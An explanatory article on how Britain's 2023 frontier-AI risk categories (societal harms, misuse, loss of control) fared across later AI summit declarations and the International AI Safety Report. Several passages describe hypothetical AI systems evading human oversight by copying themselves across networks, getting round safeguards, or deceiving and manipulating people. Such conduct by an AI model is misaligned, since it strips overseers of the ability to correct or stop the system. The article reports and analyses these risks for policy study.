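# What became of Britain's 2023 AI risk categories in later UK policy and AI summits

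## The three risk categories of 2023 and how to tell whether they lasted

The UK government's discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* sorts the risks of the most advanced AI systems into three categories: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The government released it in late October 2023, a week before hosting the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Around the same time, it founded the AI Safety Institute, a state research body that tests AI systems.

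In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the Institute's name, and in November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham declared that humans must always keep control of AI. A new name or a speech is weak evidence of what officials and researchers were working on at the time, so British policy may not have narrowed to security and later taken loss of control back in, as these two events suggest. Finding out whether the three categories lasted requires starting from an accurate picture of 2023, then looking separately at what the government said and what officials and researchers worked on.

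### What the discussion paper covered

The paper, also online as the UK government's *Frontier AI*, was never policy. The government wrote in the acknowledgements that the paper did not represent an official position or the views of the outside experts who had reviewed it, so a minister could later drop one of its headings without breaking a promise. Its main conclusion is that AI risk needs more research. The paper is useful as a baseline because it records which risks the government thought worth setting out before the Institute began its work.

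The government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 these were mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, but which models qualify changes as the technology advances. The term excludes narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

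Societal harms come from the ordinary spread of AI and can occur without anyone intending them. The paper covers them under three sub-headings: degradation of the information environment; labour market disruption; and bias, fairness and representational harms. One of its examples is a chatbot that suggests a toxic substance as a medicine. The government cited studies that found IT, finance and law most exposed to disruption, but described the overall effect on jobs as uncertain.

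Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. The paper divides it into dual-use science (abilities that serve both beneficial research and the making of biological or chemical weapons), cyber, and disinformation and influence operations. The paper cites users of underground hacking forums who claimed tools like ChatGPT helped them quickly recreate malware in many programming languages. The government thought 2023 models gave attackers only limited help because the models often made things up, but it expected that help to grow.

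Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. The paper describes two ways this could happen. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions to misaligned systems, which behave in ways their developers did not intend, until taking those decisions back becomes too costly or too hard. The government gave a real example from the United States, where medical algorithms had misdiagnosed patients, yet organisations kept delegating to such systems because they were cheaper than human judgement or at least as good. In the second, a future system works to reduce human control. It would need both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures, for example by copying itself across computer networks and adapting there, which no system could do in 2023. The government attached its strongest caveats to this category, calling catastrophic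 loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The headings roughly follow the source of the harm (nobody in particular, a malicious person, or the system itself), and they overlap. False content counts as a societal harm if it spreads by accident and as misuse if it is part of a deliberate campaign. The government also said that bias "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", which ties it to loss of control. Cyberattacks appear twice, as something criminals do with AI and as a way for an AI system to gain money, computing power or access to infrastructure. These overlaps make the categories harder to trace through later documents. A test of hacking ability may be evidence about misuse, loss of control or both, so a count by heading will sometimes misclassify it.

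### Two focus areas at Bletchley

The UK government had picked its priorities before the paper came out. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the summit, is dated 25 September, a month before the paper, and names two areas of particular focus. One is misuse, such as a "bad actor" using AI in a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other is loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions.

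The introduction covers the remaining risks in one paragraph. The government wrote that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias and discrimination, or mass automation. It thought these were best addressed through existing processes, internationally at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and domestically through its white paper on AI regulation and wider work across departments. The government last updated the page on 31 October, but an earlier copy, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), already had the same two focus areas and the same paragraph.

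Even the announcement of the discussion paper kept to this order. The UK government's press release of 26 October, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, mentions all three headings when describing the paper, but again gives the summit's focus as misuse and loss of control. It adds that delegates would also discuss risks to society.

The programme for the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government published on 16 October 2023, has four roundtables on risk: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last of these covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its participants called societal risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness,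 and equality". Participants in the loss-of-control roundtable concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. Britain published these summaries as chair of the summit and not as its own policy, so they show what delegates thought but not how the government ranked the risks.

The government was already giving societal harms less weight in September 2023, so an even balance between the three categories is the wrong baseline for judging later policy. If ministers later talked less about bias or jobs, they were continuing a choice made by an earlier government. Dropping loss of control would be a larger change, because it was one of the two subjects for which Britain had called the summit.

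### The Institute and its evaluations

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote to a House of Lords committee that the AI Safety Institute was announced on 26 October 2023 and its founding document was published on 2 November, the second day of the summit (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). That document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), cites the discussion paper and all three kinds of risk. It also sets limits on the Institute, which is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and has no say over whether a company releases a model.

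The Institute's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described four techniques:

- sets of questions that give a quick reading of a model's knowledge in some field;
- red-teaming, in which experts probe a model and try to break its safeguards;
- studies of whether people manage a harmful task better with AI than with existing tools such as web search;
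- trials of AI agents, systems that make plans and act on them with little supervision.

In one early exercise, the Institute's researchers compared language models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The test measured how much the models knew, but not whether that knowledge would bring anyone closer to making a weapon, so the Institute also planned to study people working with the models.

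The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before companies release them.

### The main dates

| Date | Event | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; founding of the AI Safety Institute | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Rishi Sunak |
| July 2024 | Labour wins the general election | Keir Starmer (Labour) |
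| February 2025 | Paris summit; the Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Keir Starmer |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Keir Starmer |
| July 2026 | New government; break-up of the science and technology department | Andy Burnham (Labour) |
| 30 November 2026 | Statement that humans must always retain control over AI | Andy Burnham |

The summits form a series. For example, the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) presents the Seoul declaration as following on from Bletchley's. Renaming the AI Safety Institute was a British decision. Kyle (2025), Labour's technology secretary at the time, told a Commons committee in a letter that he had announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* noted that this was three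 days after the Paris summit.

Burnham reorganised Whitehall as soon as he took office. He moved the Institute from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and gave online safety and disinformation to the culture department (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that experts were divided over the changes. The last date in the table comes from the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a summary of his appearance before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question prime ministers.

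### Three tests

A category of risk can last in one sense and disappear in another. It may survive in speeches after the last researcher has moved to something else, or drop out of speeches while a team carries on with it. Three questions, put to each source for each category, keep these cases apart:

- Naming: does the source name the category as a risk of its own?
- Work: does it give the category work or staff?
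- Measures: does it attach a law, money or another measure to the category?

The naming test has to go by meaning, not exact wording, because the labels changed almost at once. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute restated the paper's three risk areas as misuse, societal impacts and "autonomous systems". Its work on autonomous systems covered models that copy themselves, deceive people or build more capable models, so the label counts as loss of control. A general reference to "AI risks" does not count as naming any of the three.

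The summit introduction is a good place to try the naming test first. Misuse and loss of control clearly pass, because each has its own numbered entry. Societal harms also pass, though the UK government named them mainly to explain why the summit would focus on other risks.

The three categories fare differently on the work test. The introduction focuses the summit on misuse and loss of control, and leaves societal harms to other forums. Judged by that document alone, societal harms would fail the test. But the programme, published three weeks later, gave them one roundtable in four, a modest but real share. Judging from a single document can be too harsh, so it helps to check what else the same people issued that month.

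No category clearly passes the test on measures. The introduction contains no law or funding, and although one of the summit's five objectives was to find steps that individual organisations should take, it concerned frontier AI safety as a whole. Societal harms come closest. Although peripheral to the summit, they were the only category linked to domestic regulation, because the government cited its regulation white paper as one place where it was considering them. Later, too, if the Institute's documents don't mention bias, the reason may be that another department is responsible for it.

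The significance of a pass or a fail depends on the kind of source. Summit declarations are negotiated, so they show which risks many governments would name together, and a category may be missing because one delegation objected. Expert reports show how scientists divide up the field. The main one began as a "State of the Science" report that countries agreed on at Bletchley, and the UK government described its remit as excluding policy recommendations. It can influence a government's priorities but doesn't record them. Ministers' statements are good evidence of what they emphasised on a given day, but that emphasis tends to depend on the audience, so a speech at a security conference will probably focus on security.

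Evidence about the work itself is also incomplete. Research plans show what the Institute meant to do, and publications show only the finished work it was free to release. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it aimed to publish only a select portion of its results and that it kept the details of its methods confidential, so the lack of a published study is only weak evidence that no work took place. Laws and budgets are stronger evidence than speeches because they are harder to change, but budgets rarely break spending down by risk category. The AI Security Institute, for example, reports its funding as a single sum of £66 million a year.

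Incidents and official advice show what reached ministers before they changed their language. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), the prime minister reads MPs part of a letter he had received from the Institute the day before. The Institute's staff believed, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The letter helps to explain why Burnham spoke when he did. The Institute's plans and publications are the place to check how much work it had done on loss of control before it wrote to him.

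## What governments agreed at the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments issued six main texts at the four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and AI companies signed a seventh. None is a treaty, and no country faces a penalty for ignoring one, but they show how much governments were willing to promise.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union backed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories named both of the summit's focus areas, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". "Issues of control" is vaguer and milder than "loss of control", but it is broad enough to cover both routes in the discussion paper, in which people gradually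 hand decisions over to AI or a system works to escape human control.

The signatories were less guarded about the severity of the risks than British officials had been in the discussion paper. The officials had called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical and hotly disputed. A week later, the declaration referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, without noting that experts disagreed. The signatories said they were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI could amplify disinformation. They also broadened the definition of frontier AI to include some narrow systems with dangerous abilities, which the discussion paper had left out.

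A separate, earlier paragraph covers societal harms from AI already used in housing, schools, hospitals and courts. The signatories listed fairness, bias, privacy and transparency among the matters that need attention, mentioned manipulated and deceptive content, and called all of these "critically important". Labour market disruption is missing, although it had a sub-heading in the discussion paper, and employment appears only as a field in which organisations use AI. The signatories welcomed existing international forums' work on these societal harms, which fits Britain's September 2023 plan to leave most of them to bodies such as the OECD.

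The countries made modest promises. They resolved to cooperate more closely on frontier risks and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home, which could differ from country to country. They also agreed to support an international research network and planned to meet again in 2024. They expected more of developers, who they said have a particularly strong responsibility for the safety of unusually powerful systems. They encouraged these companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, chiefly to prevent misuse and issues of control. The declaration therefore names all three risk categories, but it directs more work at misuse and loss of control, and it attaches no law or money to any of them.

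A smaller group went a little further on the summit's second day. According to *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the UK government issued as chair, leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss testing. China was not in this group. The same eleven governments signed the leaders' texts at Seoul six months later.

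### Innovation and inclusivity join safety at Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day and ministers met on the second. The summit produced three government texts and a set of company commitments, which differ so much that reading only one would give the wrong idea of the summit.

In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". The Bletchley signatories had already supported a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and help for developing countries, but the leaders at Seoul gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. Innovation meant rules and research programmes that let an AI industry grow. Inclusivity covered closing the gap in access to AI between and within countries, as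 well as cultural, linguistic and gender diversity.

Inclusivity is mostly about who gets the benefits of AI, so it differs from the societal harms category, which is about who gets hurt as AI spreads. A government could promote inclusivity by paying for computing power in poorer countries and still do nothing about a biased recruitment tool at home. The leaders included protecting human rights, privacy and democratic values as general aims, but they did not identify bias, job losses or false content as risks. Nor did they mention misuse or loss of control. The declaration refers only to a "broad range of risks", which is too general to pass the naming test for any category.

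Its most practical part concerns institutions. The leaders supported the creation or expansion of AI safety institutes like Britain's, and they annexed a separate text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it they listed steps that their governments might take together:

- sharing information about what models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose;
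- monitoring harms and safety incidents;
- exchanging evaluations or building them jointly;
- setting up common technical resources.

They also wanted a network of institutes to carry this out. The statement names none of the three categories, and an exchange of evaluations could serve any of them. It is therefore evidence that governments meant to work on AI safety, but not of which risks they would work on.

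### Weapons and systems that evade oversight

A day later, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its safety section has the most detailed wording on misuse and loss of control of any summit text.

On misuse, the ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to "non-state actors" who wanted chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. The phrase covers terrorists and criminals but not governments. Their description of misuse was also narrower than the discussion paper's category and the Bletchley wording, because they mentioned neither cyberattacks nor disinformation.

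The ministers were more concrete about loss of control than the Bletchley signatories had been. They recognised a severe risk in a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, and copying itself and adapting without human permission. In the discussion paper, a system would need both the ability to escape control and a disposition to do so, but under the ministers' wording either could be enough to make a model a severe risk. An evaluator who found only the ability would therefore have something to report. The ministers' examples do not include the gradual handover of decisions.

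The ministers said less about societal harms. They called for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks" and asked organisations to remedy "adverse impacts", without specifying which. Under innovation, they discussed retraining workers and AI's energy use, and under inclusivity, digital literacy and linguistic diversity. They did not mention bias or false content, both of which had been raised at Bletchley.

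The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody acted to reduce them. They would do this with companies, researchers and civil society, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the last day of the summit, described this in much stronger terms, with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, went on to promise that countries would collaborate to set them. The leaders' statement from Paris nine months later contains no thresholds.

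The Seoul ministerial statement contains the most specific wording on loss of control that governments agreed at any of the summits, but its signatories differed from Bletchley's. Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time, while Brazil, Ireland and China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not. China had sent officials and companies to Seoul and, according to the UK government, took part in the ministers' safety discussions.

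### What the companies promised

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day at Seoul. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The document archive AGORA reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary, but the signatories promised more in them than governments did in any of the government texts.

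Its central idea is the risk threshold, a level of severe risk that a company decides in advance would be intolerable without adequate steps to reduce it. A company can define the threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. Someone should be able to check whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Suppose a company decides that a model poses an intolerable risk if it can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The company tests its models for that ability before release and, where appropriate, during training. If a model comes close to the threshold, the company adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. If no safeguard brings the risk below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

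The companies set these lines themselves. They agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk if published.

This makes the commitments hard to sort by category. The companies said their risk assessments should consider misuse. They also agreed to prioritise research on societal risks and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. The commitments don't explicitly mention loss of control, and they cover it only if a company counts it among its severe risks.

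People quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* understood the same agreement differently. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, welcomed a growing focus on misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, thought the agreement was about "red lines" beyond which development would be too dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the expert report that accompanied the summits, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would also be needed.

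More organisations signed the Seoul commitments later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, so work on the commitments was still going on when France took over as host and chose a different emphasis.

### Paris and the British refusal

The Paris text is a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as having signed it. The signatories include China, India and most of Europe, but not the United Kingdom or the United States.

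The signatories agreed on six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation without too much market power in a few companies;
- a good outcome for workers and labour markets;
- environmental sustainability;
- better-coordinated international governance.

Founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. Participants discussed AI's energy use, which ministers had already mentioned in Seoul, and welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. The signatories also backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs. Labour market disruption, which had been missing at Bletchley, therefore passes both the naming test and the work test.

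The Paris statement does not mention misuse or loss of control, the two Bletchley focus areas. It comes closest in a short paragraph on trust and safety, where the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which the discussion paper had split between societal harms and misuse. The statement almost reversed the British order of 2023, putting jobs, inequality and information first and touching on the Bletchley focus areas only by praising the earlier summits. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from AI safety as the main focus, although, as the title suggests, they were disappointed with the summit overall.

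Britain refused to sign the statement. A government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* agreed with much of it but said it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street also felt the statement did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

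In July 2025, Lord Effingham asked about the government's explanation in the House of Lords. In a written answer, Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, repeated the February objections almost word for word. She added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation that would fit "a broader global approach to AI security" (Twycross, 2025).

The government said it had signed other texts in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, but neither the spokesperson nor Twycross named them. The sustainability text may be the founding document of the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, though British membership is unconfirmed. The coalition had 91 partners, including ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

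Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised the decision in a press release titled *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, thought Britain was risking its reputation as a leader on safe and ethical AI. The trade body UKAI supported the decision, partly because it doubted that the industry's energy needs could be reconciled with the statement's environmental aims and partly because it hoped to work closely with American partners. The environmental objection can't be the government's whole reasoning, since it had just signed a separate text on sustainability.

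Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States, which also declined to sign the statement. Vice-President JD Vance had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. Downing Street denied any American influence. The two governments gave different reasons, with Vance objecting to too much governance and Britain complaining that the statement was unclear about governance, but this does not settle what Britain's real motive was.

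Britain's national security objection makes more sense beside the earlier texts, because the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) left out security risks that governments had named before. They had named cybersecurity and biotechnology at Bletchley, and terrorists with chemical weapons at Seoul. The statement's opening note says it deals only with civil uses of AI, as previous summits had, so Britain could hardly have expected a passage on military AI. But the same limit had not kept the other risks out of the earlier texts.

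The statement omitted both misuse and loss of control, and it dropped the thresholds that British ministers had promoted nine months earlier. The government's published reasons for not signing cited national security but mentioned neither loss of control nor the thresholds. "National security" could include a system that escapes control, but most readers would think first of hostile states, terrorists and hackers. This is the earliest sign at the summits that a British government was describing AI risk mainly as a security problem, and it came three days before Peter Kyle announced the Institute's new name. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of a few sentences from spokespeople under pressure to explain an unpopular decision.

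### New Delhi

India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Months earlier, the Atlantic Council had pointed out the contrast with Bletchley, which Britain had advertised as a summit about safety. The declaration reflects the change in name. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", and its seven pillars include access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

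The pillar closest to the 2023 categories is "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the governments described secure and robust AI as a foundation for trust and economic benefits. They noted that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry. They did not mention misuse, possible attackers or targets, or loss of control over AI systems. They came only slightly closer to naming societal harms. They wrote about reskilling workers for an economy driven by AI, but did not mention job losses, bias or false content.

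The declaration does not mention misinformation, surveillance or new pathogens, though an AFP report, published by Free Malaysia Today as *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), said it took a cautious tone on safety risks including all three.

The governments also promised little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a declaration of about three pages, usually describing a charter, platform or set of principles that the signatories only "take note" of. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that it was "another round of generic voluntary promises". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build binding law on them.

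The weak wording predates the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to European delegations on 10 February, already has the security paragraph exactly as governments later adopted it. Earlier drafts may have been stronger. The final days seem to have been spent collecting endorsements, and India's government told AFP that it had delayed publication by a day to get more. AFP reported 86 countries, while Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. The official list now has 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

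Britain and the United States are both on that list. Britain's endorsement makes its stated reasons for refusing to sign in Paris harder to accept. In 2025 the British government turned down the Paris statement because it dealt too little with national security. A year later it endorsed a declaration with a single, very general paragraph on security and less on safety than the Paris statement. Its objection to the Paris statement on governance may have mattered more than it seemed to. The Paris signatories had backed a UN dialogue on AI governance, while the New Delhi text contains little about governance beyond respect for national sovereignty. Alternatively, Britain may prefer to side with the United States, whose choice it matched both times. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", and his government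 still signed, which suggests that the declaration required little of its signatories. Two summits are too few to decide between these explanations.

Britain's aims for New Delhi had little to do with the 2023 risks. In the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), a press release from the start of the summit, ministers promised to argue for growth, jobs and better public services. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, also mentioned "robust and fair safety standards", but misuse and loss of control do not appear. Britain had put £58 million into AI for Development, a programme it launched with partners at Bletchley. The new projects included tools for 40 African languages, computing power in Cape Town and an observatory in Asia whose work would include helping to protect people's rights. Most of this is inclusivity as the Seoul summit used the term, and only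 the observatory comes close to addressing societal harms.

The declaration probably understates how much people at the summit talked about safety. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, written by participants, lists AI safety and testing among the themes of several discussions, but the agreed text does not reflect those discussions. Governments will get another chance in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

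### The texts compared

The table shows the results of the naming test for all seven texts. "Indirectly" means the signatories mentioned a subject, such as skills or rights, without presenting it as a harm caused by AI.

| Text | Societal harms | Misuse | Loss of control | Britain's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes: bias, privacy, deceptive content | Yes: "intentional misuse" | Yes: "issues of control" | Signed as host |
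| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Indirectly: rights, diversity | No | No | Signed as co-host |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | No | No | No | Signed as co-host |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Indirectly: skills, energy use | Yes: chemical and biological weapons | Yes: evading human oversight | Signed as co-host |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Yes: research on societal risks | Yes: "foreseeable use and misuse" | No | Announced with South Korea; companies signed |
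| Paris statement, 2025 | Yes: jobs, inequality, information integrity | No | No | Refused to sign |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Indirectly: skills, energy use | No | No | Signed |

In the government texts, misuse and loss of control always appear together or not at all. Governments dropped both at the same time and wrote about access, growth and skills instead. The summits did not narrow their attention to security, since the Paris and New Delhi texts should then still have mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks after loss of control had gone.

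Every declaration is a compromise, so this pattern is not a reliable guide to British opinion. Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, attributes the breadth of the New Delhi pillars to the large number of parties, which tends to dilute the language. That is plausible for New Delhi, but it doesn't explain Seoul, where eleven governments with fairly similar outlooks named no category and a group more than twice as large named two a day later. The leaders may have left the details to their ministers.

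Which country hosted each summit probably mattered more. Both government texts that name misuse and loss of control come from summits that Britain hosted or co-hosted, where it had a strong say over the agenda, whereas it was a guest in Paris and New Delhi. The two categories could have disappeared because Britain lost interest in them or because France and India had other priorities, and the texts are consistent with either explanation.

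## How the International AI Safety Report redrew the categories

The summit declarations stopped naming misuse and loss of control after Seoul, but the scientific report that governments agreed on at Bletchley covered both in every edition. The interim version came out in May 2024 for Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 for Paris, and the second in February 2026 for New Delhi. All three had the same chair, so they show how one group of researchers handled the British categories as summit hosts and priorities changed.

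### A British commission with independent writers

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, Britain announced that it had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the writers to summarising existing research on frontier AI and ruled out policy recommendations. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of rules for the project, added that the reports should cover the systems within their scope comprehensively.

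Britain also promised to provide the secretariat, and it placed most of it in the Institute. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists ten secretariat staff, eight at the Institute and two at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen, nine of them at the Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* announced the interim report alongside the Institute's own test results and a new office in San Francisco.

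The secretariat organised the reviews, but Bengio and the writers had the final say over the text. The UK government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content. In his forewords to the first two versions, Bengio wrote that Britain's agreement to the writers' complete independence had been important to him.

### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim version, sorted the risks into three categories that later editions kept. Malicious use is harm that people cause on purpose. Malfunctions cause harm even though the user does not intend any. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy, and not directly from what a single model can do. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

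Bengio and colleagues also preferred "general-purpose AI", a slightly broader term, to "frontier AI". The discussion paper had excluded AlphaFold as a narrow system, but they counted its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks.

The discussion paper's misuse category became malicious use with few changes. Its three sub-headings (dual-use science, cyber and disinformation) all have counterparts in the interim report, which kept the phrase "dual use science". The January 2025 report renamed that part "biological and chemical attacks". Both reports also cover a fourth subject, fake content that harms individuals, such as phishing scams and pornographic deepfakes.

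The International AI Safety Report moved loss of control from a category of its own to a kind of malfunction, alongside bias and unreliable products that invent legal citations. The new heading fits some scenarios awkwardly. The 2025 and 2026 editions consider a person who deliberately designs or instructs a system to escape human control, which is closer to misuse than to a malfunction.

The gradual handover of decisions to AI, the first of the two routes in the discussion paper, became less prominent in later reports. The interim report treated pressure to delegate as one of the causes of loss of control. The January 2025 report called the handover "passive" loss of control, gave it a paragraph, and devoted the rest of the section to "active" cases, in which a system undermines control. The 2026 edition reduced the passive kind to a footnote, which referred readers to a systemic risk called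 "risks to human autonomy". Anyone who looks for loss of control in the 2026 edition only under that heading will therefore miss one of the two routes.

Systemic risks are the nearest match for societal harms, but of the discussion paper's three sub-headings, only labour market disruption moved there whole. Bias became a malfunction. The International AI Safety Report split the degraded information environment, treating deliberate falsehoods as malicious use and accidental ones mainly as a reliability problem. A chatbot that suggests a toxic substance as a medicine was a societal harm in the discussion paper but would be a malfunction in the report. The report's first two versions also listed the global divide in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright as systemic risks. None of these had a sub-heading under societal harms in 2023, though the UK government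 had covered market power in the discussion paper, outside the three categories.

| Subject in the 2023 discussion paper | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Loss of control: systems that resist control | Malfunction | Malfunction ("active") | Malfunction |
| Loss of control: gradual handover | Malfunction | Malfunction ("passive") | Footnote; partly a systemic risk |
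| Societal harms: information environment | Malicious use and malfunction | Malicious use and malfunction | Malicious use and malfunction |
| Societal harms: labour market | Systemic risk | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |
| Societal harms: bias | Malfunction | Malfunction | Left out |

### Why bias disappeared and jobs stayed

The interim report called bias a well-evidenced and unsolved problem. It cited commercial facial recognition with racial bias, systems that disadvantaged older job seekers, and sign-language datasets that mostly represent American Sign Language. The January 2025 report listed bias among the harms that were already well established, and by then the evidence had grown. Researchers had found that language models respond differently to African American Vernacular English than to Standard American English. Mathematical results complicated attempts to fix the problem, because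 they suggested that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, although some researchers thought that developers could meet several of them fairly well in practice.

A year later, the report no longer had sections on bias, the environment, privacy or copyright. Bengio and colleagues explained that they had narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because analysis is most useful where the science is least certain. Bias had not been solved, and the strength of the evidence for it may even have counted against including it. But they did not apply this rule strictly, since they kept scams and deepfakes while describing those harms as well documented.

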